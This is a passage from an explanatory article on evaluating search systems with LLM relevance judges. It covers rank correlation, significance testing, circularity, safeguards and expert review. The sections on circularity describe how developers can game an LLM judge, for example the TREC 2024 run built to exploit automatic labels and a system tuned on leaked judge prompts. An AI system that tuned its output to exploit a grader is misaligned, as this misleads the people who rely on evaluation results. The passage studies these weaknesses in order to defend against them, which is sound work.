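The drop to 0.51 seems less alarming than the same figure for 2024, when the two sets of labels ranked different systems first. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison to show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from luck.

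Agichtein and colleagues tested two Claude models from late 2026 on the older Deep Learning tracks. Given UMBRELA's prompt and a few graded examples from other queries, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked the runs with a tau of 0.90 to 0.95, and the cheaper Haiku 5.5 with a tau of 0.91 to 0.93. On the ten best runs, every automatic method in the study had a lower tau, which varied from year to year. The models may have seen some of the tracks' relevance labels in training.

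Two studies of Brazilian Portuguese collections use a different kind of text and compare far fewer systems. For *NormasTCU*, the table gives the range of tau across its six combinations of model and prompt.

| Measure | Tau with the experts' ranking |
|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | 0.81–0.92 |
| MRR | 0.83–0.94 |
| P@10 | 0.79–0.87 |
| R@10 | 0.77–0.85 |

The P@10 ranking suffers because the systems' true scores are so close, all between 0.137 and 0.191. With 46 queries, a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about five relevant documents in total, so a few false positives are enough to reorder the systems. *NormasTCU* also reports 90% intervals for tau, obtained by resampling the queries. Most of them reached below 0.9, so even the highest tau values don't establish that the rankings are equivalent.

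The most lenient judge's labels ranked systems better than those of a less lenient judge. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 mini graded documents 0.47 points too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 2, and its tau for nDCG@10 was 0.92. DeepSeek-V3.2 graded only 0.08 points too high, but its tau was 0.81. The difference in tau comes to about six pairs of systems, so it may be chance, but it fits the algebra, in which uniform leniency shrinks the gaps between systems' scores without changing their order.

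Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, tried a cheaper kind of judge on the same documents. Jev, a 2026 model from TypeSafe AI, reads text and returns a choice and a probability instead of a written reply. Its labels matched the experts' exactly for only 55% of the audit court's documents and 65% of a set of legislative proposals. The system rankings based on its labels were still close to those based on the experts' labels, with a tau for nDCG@10 of 0.92 for the court documents and 0.93 for the proposals. However, one of the 15 systems tested on the court documents fell from eighth place to 11th.

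### Measures for a close contest

Researchers who care about the top of a ranking can use a version of Kendall's tau that gives it more weight, called τ_AP. Go down the judge's ranking from second place to last. At each rank *i*, take the share of the systems above that really belong above. Then average these shares and rescale the result so that a perfect ranking scores 1:

τ_AP = (2 / (*N* − 1)) · Σ *C*(*i*) / (*i* − 1) − 1

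Here *N* is the number of systems, *C*(*i*) is the number of systems correctly placed above the one at rank *i*, and the sum runs from *i* = 2 to *N*. With ten systems, swapping any two neighbours gives an ordinary tau of 0.96. τ_AP is 0.78 if the swap is between first and second place, but 0.98 if it is between ninth and tenth.

Tau and τ_AP can differ a good deal for the same labels, as these results from Agichtein and colleagues show. Each cell gives tau, then τ_AP.

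| Labels | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.90 / 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.92 / 0.76 | 0.91 / 0.87 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.56 |

In 2020, Haiku's tau would pass Voorhees's threshold for equivalent rankings, while its τ_AP of 0.76 points to mistakes near the top.

*Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) also used rank-biased overlap, which compares which systems appear in the top one, top two, top three and so on, with most of the weight set on the first three or four systems. For GPT-4's labels and nDCG, the overlap was 0.93 in 2019, when tau was 0.80, and 0.54 in 2020, when tau was 0.90. The year with the higher tau therefore had worse agreement at the top of the ranking. But a statistic that depends mostly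 on three or four systems will vary a lot by chance, so τ_AP is probably the better default for comparing 30 or more systems.

Rank correlation is not very informative when there are only a few systems to rank. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five LLM judges with human votes on nine chat systems. Kendall's tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, but a judge with a tau of 0.67 disagreed with the human votes on only four more of the 36 system pairs than a judge with 0.89. Random errors alone could have produced every value, so tau couldn't show whether a judge was biased.

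For two finalists, tau can only be 1 or −1. It is more useful to calculate the difference between the two systems' scores on the same queries, once with human labels and once with LLM labels, and to get a confidence interval for each difference by resampling the queries. If both intervals lie entirely on the same side of zero, the LLM labels have helped. If the LLM interval is narrow and the human one is wide, the LLM interval's precision may be misleading, because resampling queries doesn't reveal a bias that affects the LLM labels on all of them.

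### False, missed and opposite findings

Researchers usually have to show that a new system beats an older one by a statistically significant margin, one that chance variation between queries would rarely produce. Replacing human labels with LLM labels can make an insignificant difference significant, make a significant difference insignificant, or reverse which system is significantly better.

Otero and colleagues tested every pair of runs from five years of the Deep Learning track for significant differences in nDCG. GPT-4's labels reproduced 92% to 98% of the significant differences found with human labels. But they also produced significant differences for 54% to 94% of the pairs that did not differ significantly under human labels, which looks like a very high rate of false positives.

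Much of the false-finding rate comes from the experiment's design. The queries with GPT-4 labels were different from those with human labels, and there were far more of them, for instance 157 against 43 in 2019. With more queries, smaller differences between systems become statistically significant. When Otero and colleagues drew equal numbers of queries, the rate of false findings fell to between 36% and 67%.

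Even the lower rates overstate the judge's errors, because the two query sets still didn't overlap. Suppose one system is slightly better than another, and a test on 50 queries has a 40% chance of detecting the difference. Even with perfect labels, a second set of 50 queries would give a significant result in 40% of the cases where the first set didn't. The rates for 2019 to 2022, between 36% and 45%, could arise this way with few labelling errors. The 67% for 2023 is harder to explain this way, though about three-quarters of the queries that GPT-4 labelled that year were synthetic. Splitting the human-labelled queries in half and comparing the halves would have given a baseline.

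Alaofi and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same queries for people and models. They compared 1,953 pairs of runs from 2021 and 4,950 from 2022 by nDCG@10. They also fitted a line to the ranked runs' scores to measure how steeply they fall from the best run to the worst. The table gives each figure for 2021, then 2022.

| Judge | Steepness relative to human labels | Pairs significant under only one set of labels |
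|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 115% / 112% | 7% / 6% |
| GPT-4 | 97% / 90% | 8% / 10% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 73% / 76% | 10% / 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% / 41% | 18% / 19% |

Most of the nine models understated the differences between runs and missed real improvements more often than they produced false ones. GPT-4o did the opposite. Random label errors make real differences harder to detect with a significance test because they add variation unrelated to the systems. Understating the differences doesn't have this effect on its own, because the variation between queries shrinks along with them.

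For the larger models, no pair of search systems had a significant difference in one direction under human labels and in the other under LLM labels. This happened for one pair with Claude 3 Haiku, one with GPT-3.5 and seven with Llama 3 8B. The result for the larger models is reassuring, but many of the pairs differed widely in performance. Reversals are most likely between systems that perform similarly, and the differences between those are rarely significant under human labels.

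The two studies disagree less than they seem to. They use different queries and also divide by different totals. Otero and colleagues count false findings as a share of the pairs without a significant difference under human labels, while the last column of the table is a share of all pairs. If all of GPT-4's mismatches in that column were false findings, they would make up about 28% of the pairs without such a difference in 2021 and 38% in 2022. Otero and colleagues found 36% and 45% for those years with equal numbers of queries. The remaining gap is about as large as one would expect from changing the queries.

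An LLM judge can agree well with human raters and still produce false findings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) works through a study of four conditions that don't really differ. The judge's quadratic kappa with human raters was 0.66, which many researchers would call substantial. Yet its uncorrected scores led to a false finding because its bias differed across the conditions.

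### When a high overall tau is enough

A high tau is enough to justify using LLM labels to sort a large and varied set of search systems. A team with 40 configurations of a search engine can use them to discard the worst 30, as the TREC 2025 ensemble would have allowed. The labels are also good enough for detecting a large drop in quality after a software update, or for an initial check on whether an idea is worth pursuing. In all of these uses, ranking two nearly equal systems in the wrong order does little harm.

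Choosing between the last few candidates or claiming to have beaten the best published system requires human labels on the queries where the systems differ. It is also necessary to check the scores separately, since tau depends only on their order.

Tau is also specific to the runs used to compute it. Validating a judge on keyword and dense retrieval systems measures its errors on the kinds of passages those systems return. A new kind of system may return irrelevant passages that the judge more often labels as relevant, which means a higher *f* in the algebra, and earlier correlations would not reveal this.

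## Circularity and overfitting to the LLM judge

Most teams in the TREC comparisons did not design their search systems around the LLM judge. When a team does, or when its system happens to use the judge's model, the evaluation becomes circular because the same or a similar model helps produce and grade the results. The system can then score well by making the same mistakes as the judge.

### Labelling and ranking as the same task

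An LLM judge and a reranker both predict how relevant a document is to a query. A developer can turn a judge into a reranker just by using it to grade the retrieved documents and sorting them by grade. Soboroff concludes that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem.

In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse by having rerankers assign labels for five years of TREC's Deep Learning track. One of them, Rank1-7B, was trained only to rank but came close to UMBRELA with GPT-4o, which was built for judging. Rank1-7B agreed with NIST's assessors at a kappa of 0.38 to 0.48, depending on the year, and UMBRELA at 0.42 to 0.50. The researchers state that rerankers did better than UMBRELA in 40% to 50% of cases, but this seems to count only the best reranker in each comparison. When the rerankers gave direct yes-or-no labels, three of their 30 kappas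 matched or beat UMBRELA's.

The following example, with invented grades, shows why this causes trouble. An assessor and an LLM judge grade the same five passages.

| Passage | Assessor | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 2 |

System X uses the judge's model as its reranker and returns A, B, C, E, D. System Y returns A, D, C, B, E, which is the assessor's order.

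| System | nDCG@5, judge's labels | nDCG@5, assessor's labels |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Y | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The judge's labels would give System X a score of 1.00 no matter how poor they were. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel et al., 2025) compares this to declaring BM25's top ten results relevant and then finding that BM25 has perfect precision. The flaw is obvious in that example but harder to notice when the labels come from a language model.

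### How the judge's model gets into a system

Circularity arises most directly when a retrieval system uses the same model that labeled the benchmark. A team may pick GPT-4o as its reranker because it works well, without knowing that the benchmark's labels also come from GPT-4o. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on automatic report grading, points out that a similar prompt can have the same effect.

Even a system that contains no language model can overfit to the judge. If developers try 50 versions and keep the one that scores highest under a public judge such as UMBRELA, they select partly for real quality and partly for agreement with UMBRELA's errors. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme form of this in *Insider Knowledge*, using systems that write reports. An LLM judge checked each report against questions and answers that people had prepared. The researchers adapted their own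 system to the judge, and it reached near-perfect scores when it had access to parts of the evaluation, such as the judge's prompts or the prepared questions. They simulated these leaks, but their system also sometimes guessed one of the prepared questions unaided. Developers could therefore gain some of this advantage without a leak or bad intent.

Circularity can also enter through training data, where it is harder to see. Many retrieval models are trained on synthetic queries. If the same language model generated both the training and the test queries, the retrieval model has already been trained on that model's phrasing and choice of questions. The closest test is in the 2024 study by Rahmani and colleagues. The T5 model that generated some of the TREC 2023 queries had been trained on MS MARCO, as had monoT5, a common reranker. Systems built on T5 models showed almost no advantage on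 the T5 queries. But there were only 13 such queries, and other systems in the track had probably been trained on MS MARCO too, which would hide an advantage.

### The TREC 2024 run and simulation

In TREC's 2024 RAG track, the run uwc1 fell from fifth place under the automatic labels to 28th under NIST's. A University of Waterloo team had designed it to exploit automatic evaluation. Clarke and Dietz describe how the team merged the top 20 passages from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade them. GPT-4o then compared the highest-graded passages in pairs. These comparisons decided the final order, and the grades broke ties.

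The same team's second run, uwc2, also used LLM grades. It reordered the organisers' baseline run with an LLM relevance prompt, which moved the baseline from seventh to third place under automatic labels and from ninth to fourth under human ones. Both of the team's runs did very well under automatic labels, but the first was much weaker under human labels.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did this. They reordered every submitted run by the track's UMBRELA labels, then scored the new runs once with those labels and once with NIST's. The table shows Kendall's tau between the two resulting system rankings, along with the tau for the original runs where they report it.

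| Systems compared | Original runs | Reordered runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

A tau of −0.40 among five systems means that seven of the ten pairs of systems were in opposite orders. Twelve reordered runs had an nDCG above 0.95 under UMBRELA's labels, which suggests almost no room for improvement, but the same runs scored between 0.68 and 0.72 under NIST's labels.

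The inflated scores are stronger evidence of circularity than the fall in tau. Reordering every run by the same grades makes the runs more alike, since they then differ mainly in which passages they retrieved. Any imperfect judge would have more trouble ranking such similar runs, which could lower tau even without circularity. Reordering the runs by another model's grades would show how much of the fall comes from this similarity. The negative tau is also weak evidence by itself, since it comes from ten pairs of very similar systems and 27 queries.

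Reordering the runs by UMBRELA's grades also consistently raised their scores under human labels. TREC's rules allow developers to build a judge into their systems, and these gains give them a good reason to do so. A better judge is therefore more likely to be part of the systems it grades.

### A routine entry in TREC 2026

*DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrieval system that ranks and filters documents using the prompt from UMBRELA, the LLM judge on which the track's official scoring is based. Two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-14B, grade documents with this prompt, and their grades receive half the weight in the initial ranking. GPT-5.6 then reorders the top 30 documents. The system submits a document only if at least one of the small models grades it 2 or higher, which is also the official cutoff for relevance.

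The team chose the weights using 22 narratives from 2025, labelled by GPT-5.5, Qwen and Ministral. Two of these three judges were also part of the system. Adding GPT-5.6 as a reranker raised nDCG@10 by 0.053 under GPT-5.5's labels and by 0.010 under Ministral's, but lowered it by 0.015 under Qwen's. This is what one would expect if each judge favoured models from its own family, though GPT-5.5 may also be the better judge. The comparison included no human labels that could distinguish between these explanations.

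The team's models had accepted every submitted document using UMBRELA's prompt, but the official evaluation counted only 45.5% of them as relevant. Sharing a prompt evidently does not guarantee high scores when the models differ. The system scored higher when people wrote the facts that its documents had to cover (0.91) than when the facts were generated automatically (0.69), so there is no sign in these figures that it was overrated.

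### Bias towards related rankers

Other studies look for the same effect in systems not built to match a judge. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, researchers at Google DeepMind had several language models rerank the top 100 BM25 results for queries from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. For comparison, they also sorted the results by NIST's labels, which gives the best possible order under those labels. Gemini models then graded the results with UMBRELA's prompt. The table gives nDCG@10 under NIST's labels, then under Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

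| Ranking | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of NIST's labels | 0.892 / 0.864 | 0.871 / 0.824 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash reranker | 0.747 / 0.947 | 0.699 / 0.933 |
| FLAN-UL2 reranker | 0.734 / 0.928 | 0.718 / 0.917 |
| BM25 | 0.506 / 0.712 | 0.483 / 0.719 |

When scored with Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, every LLM reranker in the study beat the ranking based on human labels. The researchers call this a clear and substantial bias towards LLM rankers.

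Part of the reversal also arises because sorting by NIST's labels and then scoring with them is circular. That ranking benefits from every mistake and personal preference of the assessors. A second human assessor would also score it lower, though probably not below all the rerankers. Because Google made both the judge and all the rerankers, the experiment also can't separate a bias toward LLM rankings in general from a bias toward rankings by related models.

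The advantage doesn't seem to come from writing style. The same researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the documents in 4,000 query-document pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rewrites no higher grades than the originals. This differs from chat grading, where several studies have found that models give higher grades to text like their own. In retrieval, the rankers and the judge apparently rate the same documents as relevant, regardless of who wrote them.

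The evidence from the TREC 2023 track is weaker. In 2024, Rahmani and colleagues plotted the scores of systems based on GPT, T5, both or neither, and saw "little to no bias" towards systems that shared a model with the benchmark. A year later, a team including four of the same researchers analysed 5,740 scores from the track with a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates how much each factor adds to a score while allowing for some runs being better than others overall. Each score was for one run on one query, calculated from either GPT-4's labels or human labels.

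The table shows how much more or less certain systems and queries gained from GPT-4's labels than others did. Mean average precision (MAP) rewards a run for ranking all the relevant documents near the top.

| Extra effect of GPT-4's labels | MAP | nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-based systems | +0.032 (*p* = 0.006) | +0.018 (*p* = 0.25) |
| T5-based systems | −0.001 (*p* = 0.93) | +0.008 (*p* = 0.69) |
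| Systems with both | −0.027 (*p* = 0.014) | +0.003 (*p* = 0.83) |
| Queries written by GPT-4 | +0.026 (*p* = 0.049) | −0.040 (*p* = 0.030) |

The first three rows compare each group with systems that use neither GPT nor T5. GPT-based systems gained an extra 0.032 in MAP, which Rahmani and colleagues (2025) interpret as a small bias in GPT-4's judgments toward systems like itself.

The other coefficients make that interpretation doubtful. GPT-4's labels lowered MAP relative to the comparison group for systems that combined GPT with T5, even though those systems also used a GPT model. The effect for GPT-4's own queries changes sign between the two measures. The analysis tested 16 such interactions, so one or two small *p*-values could arise by chance, and a strict correction for 16 tests would require *p* below about 0.003. The regression also assumes that all runs of one type gain equally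 from GPT-4's labels, which probably makes the *p*-values too small. The 2025 analysis gives reason to doubt the earlier null result, but it doesn't establish that the bias exists. If the bias is real, it is small compared with GPT-4's general leniency, and the researchers expect it to matter less for comparing systems than for absolute scores.

Meng and colleagues found much stronger preferences when rerankers were the judges. They tested eight rerankers from the monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1 families. Rank1 is newer and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Each judge rated its own ranking highest, followed by the rankings of other models in its family. The preference for its own ranking is almost unavoidable, because a reranker that labels a document relevant has usually also ranked it near the top.

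Their results across families are more informative. The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges rated each other's rankings second best and put Rank1 much lower, sometimes close to plain BM25. Rank1 also scored below the other two families on human labels, but well above BM25. monoT5 is built on Google's T5 and RankLLaMA on Meta's Llama 2, so a judge built on another company's model can still favour one kind of system over another.

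### Whether a judge limits what a benchmark can measure

Soboroff argues that an LLM judge sets a ceiling on the performance a benchmark can measure. A measure such as nDCG gives its highest score to a ranking that follows the labels exactly. A system better than the judge must disagree with it somewhere, which lowers the system's score. System Y in the example ranks the passages perfectly but scores only 0.94. For the same reason, Soboroff expects a new model to look worse than the older model that made the labels.

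He accepts that human labels also limit how good a system a benchmark can measure. He still prefers them because search systems are meant to understand documents as well as people do, so human performance is a sensible ideal. A new kind of system can also score too low against human labels if it retrieves documents that nobody labeled. In the study by Meng and colleagues, 12% to 29% of Rank1's top ten results had no human label and counted as irrelevant, compared with 1% to 5% for the older reranker families. The researchers suspect that many of Rank1's unlabeled results were good.

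The ceiling limits scores more than comparisons between systems. If 95% of one system's results are relevant and 90% of another's, a judge with GPT-4's error rates on TREC 2023 would give them observed precisions of 0.63 and 0.60. The judge still ranks them correctly on average, although it makes far more mistakes than either system. The ranking can be wrong when a competing system shares the judge's errors, as system X does. Soboroff's warning therefore depends largely on his other claim, that the systems under test will certainly contain the model that made the labels. The TREC entries suggest that this is increasingly realistic.

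Thomas and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, agree that retrieval and evaluation are the same task and that measurement fails unless the labels are better than the systems being evaluated. In the past, evaluation had far more resources than retrieval. A search engine has a few keywords and less than a second, while an assessor can have a full description of what the searcher needs and several days.

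But they call a ban on LLM labels a false solution. One objection is that it's unclear where to draw the line, such as whether a doctor may help a system sort medical documents if another doctor labels them. Their main objection is that a ban leaves the human labels untested. For example, links between pages are extremely useful for web search, but several teams in the early years of TREC's web track concluded that links didn't improve search, because TREC's tasks and relevance criteria didn't represent how people used the web.

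Thomas and colleagues add that a disagreement between human and LLM labels doesn't show which is wrong. To find out, someone has to compare both with the judgments of people who had the information need. This is a fair criticism of Clarke and Dietz's simulation, because the 2024 queries came from Bing users. NIST's assessors had to guess what those users wanted, so their ranking of the top five systems may be wrong.

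Despite this criticism, System X's circular score gives no information about X's quality, because X gets 1.00 from its own judge whether the judge is right or wrong. Human labels can reveal this problem even if they are imperfect, provided that the system had no access to them.

Thomas and colleagues propose limits on what a system may cost rather than a ban, since running an elaborate judge on every search is impractical at web scale. This protection is likely to weaken as models become cheaper, and the 2026 entry already used a model with nine billion parameters. They also suggest improving the evaluation whenever systems approach a perfect score. That is sensible, but it requires someone to notice that the score doesn't reflect what searchers want.

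### Safeguards

Dietz and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluation campaigns hide the judge's model and prompt from participants, and change or combine judges. Hiding these details prevents exact copying, but the Waterloo team used a different prompt from UMBRELA's and still came fifth, so a rough imitation can be enough to rank highly. Keeping the judge secret permanently also makes the labels impossible to reproduce, so organisers could publish the details after teams have submitted their runs and use a different judge the next year.

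Another common defence is to choose a judge from a different model family. *DoGMaTiQ*, for example, relies on the separation between Claude and Llama. Using a different family should reduce the advantage of systems that use the judge's exact model, but it doesn't make the errors independent, as the preferences between monoT5 and RankLLaMA show. A panel of several families can have a similar problem. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which graded chatbot answers, judges from different families agreed 98.9% of the time. But when only two judges were available, the tie-breaks consistently went against one vendor, and completing the panel reversed all 12 of those decisions.

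Dietz and colleagues suggest leaving out the vote of any judge related to the system it is grading. But different panels then grade different systems, and if the omitted judge is lenient, the system loses points that its competitors keep. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* recommends the same judge configuration for every system, which seems safer for a ranking. A benchmark builder can still publish each judge's results separately, so readers can see whether a system wins only under judges related to it.

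Fresh queries protect against systems that have memorised old labels or that developers have tuned to particular questions. They don't help against a system that contains the judge's model, because it will grade documents for new queries much as the judge does. The queries of the 2024 RAG track were new, and uwc1 still got its inflated rank. Fresh queries also don't remove the advantage of systems trained on a model's earlier queries if that same model writes all the new ones.

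Giving the judge information that the systems lack is more promising. Soboroff makes an exception for a model that has learned from human labels for the test queries, because systems using the same model without those labels can't reproduce its decisions. Keller and colleagues' judges, which used two labelled documents per query, are a limited version of this. This approach requires some human work on every query, and the labelled documents have to stay private while teams develop their systems.

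Builders can also measure how vulnerable their benchmark is before release by reordering a few existing runs by the judge's grades, as Clarke and Dietz did, and comparing the gain under the judge's labels with the gain under human labels. If the gain is much larger under the judge's labels, a high score on the benchmark may mean only that a system resembles the judge.

The most dependable safeguard is a set of queries with human labels that developers never see. It works against all three routes, because a system can't gain on it just by sharing the judge's errors. If a new version scores higher under the judge but no higher on these queries, the improvement is probably overfitting. The set must be large enough to detect the improvement. Each use also weakens it, because a team that repeatedly chooses the version with the best hidden score starts to fit that set too. Dietz and colleagues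 propose that a trusted organisation keep the hidden queries. That organisation could also limit how often each team tests against them.

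## Designing an expert review

Human labels can expose an LLM judge's errors only if the people who assign them understand the task and work independently of the judge. In an expert review, such people check a sample of a benchmark's queries and labels to estimate how many of the rest are wrong. The following plan suits a benchmark of a few hundred queries with LLM labels from 0 to 3:

1. Draw 50 queries at random.
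2. Have two reviewers read each query without its source passage. Each writes down what the searcher wants and decides whether the query is clear and realistic.
3. Show them the source passage, if there is one. They check whether it answers the query and whether the query copies from it, then agree on one written description of the information need.
4. For each query, draw two documents of each grade, plus two unlabelled documents that other search systems rank highly. Shuffle the ten.
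5. Have each reviewer grade the ten documents alone, without seeing the benchmark's labels, and mark the sentence that decided each grade.
6. Have a third expert settle the differences.
7. Compare the settled grades with the benchmark's labels, and calculate an error rate for each grade.

### What to check

Reviewers should judge whether a query is clear before they see its source passage, since a question about "the second solution" seems clear to anyone who has just read about two solutions. Two reviewers should each write down the information need they infer from the query. If their descriptions differ, the query is unclear, and any label for it depends on a guess about what it means.

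An unclear query is different from a hard one. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* by imagining five experienced people who see only the instructions. A task is defective if most of them would fail because they couldn't tell what it required. If they would understand the task but struggle to do it, it is only difficult and should stay.

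It's harder to judge whether a query is realistic, because reviewers differ in how strict they are. Mixing in real queries without identifying them gives a baseline. For TREC 2023, NIST's assessors rejected real queries about as often as synthetic ones.

Reviewers have to search the collection themselves to find out whether a query is answerable. In TREC's 2024 RAG track, NIST's assessors found no passages even related to three of the queries. GPT-4o had already removed the passages it had labeled irrelevant to those queries, so the assessors couldn't tell whether the collection lacked an answer or GPT-4o had removed it.

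A program can count the words a query shares with its source passage, so reviewers should look for problems that this count misses, such as a disease name that the searcher could have learned only from the answer.

To check labels, reviewers need the grade definitions and some worked examples. Thomas and colleagues found it helpful to start with examples of bad results, and they recommend deciding in advance how to handle ambiguous ones. On the four-grade scale, the most important question is whether the passage contains any part of an answer. When reviewers mark the sentence that decided the grade, it is easier to spot mistakes and to see when a reviewer has supplied a fact that the passage lacks.

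### Who should review

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, distinguish three kinds of assessor and found low agreement between them:

| Assessor | Created the topic | Expert in the search task |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Yes | Yes |
| Silver | No | Yes |
| Bronze | No | No |

Thomas and colleagues adopt these terms in their 2026 paper and treat gold labels as the standard for judging all others.

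A synthetic query has no gold assessor, because nobody had the information need. The best substitute is a subject expert who adopts the need and writes it down before reading any documents. In the 2024 RAG track, where the queries came from unknown Bing users, NIST let its assessors choose topics that interested them, which probably helped but didn't make them gold assessors. Someone building a benchmark for a university chatbot can do better by asking students to bring their own questions and grade the results.

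The right reviewer also depends on what needs checking. Students can best judge whether a student would type a query, while checking a question about Medicare's rules requires someone who knows Medicare.

*MRMR*, the 2025 benchmark of expert-level questions with images, gives an idea of how long labelling takes. Most of its 24 annotators were university students who labelled documents in their own subject, so they were roughly silver assessors. They spent about ten minutes on each question, which had up to eight candidate documents, and a validator spent another four minutes. The researchers advised annotators to do at most ten questions a day. At that pace, the plan above would take each reviewer about ten hours, spread over a week.

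Even experts are inconsistent. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which assessors saw two nearly identical documents for the same information need and agreed with themselves only 76% to 85% of the time. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022), a large study of human labelling, found that fatigue, time of day, day of the week and switching between tasks all affected labelling. It therefore makes sense to keep sessions short and to repeat a few documents to see whether each reviewer gives the same grade twice.

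Reviewers' mistakes matter most when a benchmark has few label errors. A single reviewer who misgrades one document in 20 would report ten errors in a set of 200 correct labels. This is the main reason to pay for two reviewers and a third expert.

Builders can also test reviewers with documents of known quality. Thomas and colleagues use "controlled degradations", making a result worse in a particular way and seeing whether the evaluation detects it. Builders could similarly delete the answer from a relevant passage and check that reviewers give it a lower grade.

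### Settling disagreements

When the reviewers' grade differs from the benchmark's label, either one could be wrong, as Thomas and colleagues point out. They have sometimes found that the gold label was the mistake. Upadhyay and colleagues found doubtful human labels when they read passages from the 2024 RAG track on which GPT-4o and NIST's assessors disagreed.

For the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a document about cancer in people of Ashkenazi Jewish, or Eastern European, heritage, while GPT-4o gave it a 0. Upadhyay and colleagues agree with GPT-4o's grade, because the query presumably refers to the east coast of the United States.

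Another query asked what change Marius, a Roman general, made in the Roman empire. The document was a set of clues that described Marius accurately without naming him, for example as a lower-class Roman who rose to command the army. GPT-4o gave it the top grade and the assessor gave it a 0. GPT-4o correctly identified Marius, but its grade is debatable, because someone who has to ask about Marius may not recognise him from clues, and rising to command an army isn't a change to the empire.

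In a third case, an assessor seems to have raised a passage's label from 1 to 3 for a query about the social issues that goth rock addressed. The passage mentions goth only in passing, and the track reserves a 3 for passages dedicated to the query.

When two reviewers disagree, the expert who settles the case should see both grades and the reasons for them, but not who gave which. If the reviewers understood the query differently, the benchmark builder should describe the query more clearly or drop it. If they interpreted a grade differently, the builder should write a rule (for example, on whether a passage must name its subject) and have them regrade the documents it affects. In the remaining cases, one of the reviewers probably made a mistake.

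Averaging experts' grades is quicker but can hide disagreement about what a query means. *NormasTCU* averaged its experts' grades and rounded the result to get a reference label. If two experts understand an ambiguous query differently and give grades of 0 and 2, the average is 1, which neither of them chose.

Discarding disputed documents has a different drawback. For its knowledge questions, *MRMR* kept documents on which GPT-5 and the human experts agreed and dropped the ambiguous ones, which made up 30% to 60% depending on the field. The remaining labels should contain fewer errors, but the benchmark loses many of the borderline documents that could distinguish a good system from a very good one.

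### How many labels to check

Suppose reviewers check 200 labels drawn at random and find ten errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but another sample of 200 might have contained six errors or 15. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the error rate in the sample, *n* is the number of labels checked, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This formula suits rare errors because, unlike the simpler textbook formula, it never gives a negative error rate.

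| Errors | Labels checked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 2.2%–11.2% |
| 10 | 200 | 2.7%–9.0% |
| 40 | 800 | 3.7%–6.7% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval for the error rate requires checking about four times as many labels. A sample of 200 labels is enough to distinguish a benchmark with 5% errors from one with 20%, but not from one with 8%.

If a review finds no errors in a random sample of 120 labels, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 2.5%. At that rate, a sample of 120 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.975¹²⁰ ≈ 0.048). This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of labels checked.

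### Which labels to check

The formula is valid only if every label is a separate random draw, but label errors often come in groups. Suppose a judge misreads 5% of queries and mislabels every document for those queries, but makes no other mistakes. Reviewers who check ten labels for each of 20 queries then have a 36% chance of drawing no misread queries and so finding no errors. With 50 queries, the chance falls to 8%. For a fixed number of labels, reviewers should therefore check more queries with fewer labels each, and the interval should come from resampling queries.

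It makes sense to sample queries and check several labels for each, even though checking one label from each of several hundred queries would give the narrowest interval. Reviewers need time to work out what a searcher wanted, but they have to do it only once per query. Seeing several documents together also helps them apply the grades consistently and can reveal that a group of errors comes from one misreading.

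Within each query, reviewers should sample each grade separately, because some grades are rare. The pools GPT-4o graded for the 301 queries of the 2024 RAG track averaged 360 passages, of which only 20 had a grade of 3. A random sample of 400 labels would include about 22 of these, too few to estimate an error rate well. The next table uses invented errors to compare such a sample with one that takes 100 labels of each grade.

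| GPT-4o's grade | Share of pool | Labels in a random 400 | Labels checked | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 147 | 100 | 4 |
| 1 | 40% | 159 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 18% | 72 | 100 | 30 |
| 3 | 6% | 22 | 100 | 20 |

The reviewers found errors in 64 of 400 labels, or 16%, but high grades make up a larger share of the sample than of the pool. Weighting each grade's error rate by its share of the pool gives an error rate of 12% for the benchmark. The builder should therefore record how many labels in the pool each checked label represents. These counts are also needed to correct the systems' scores.

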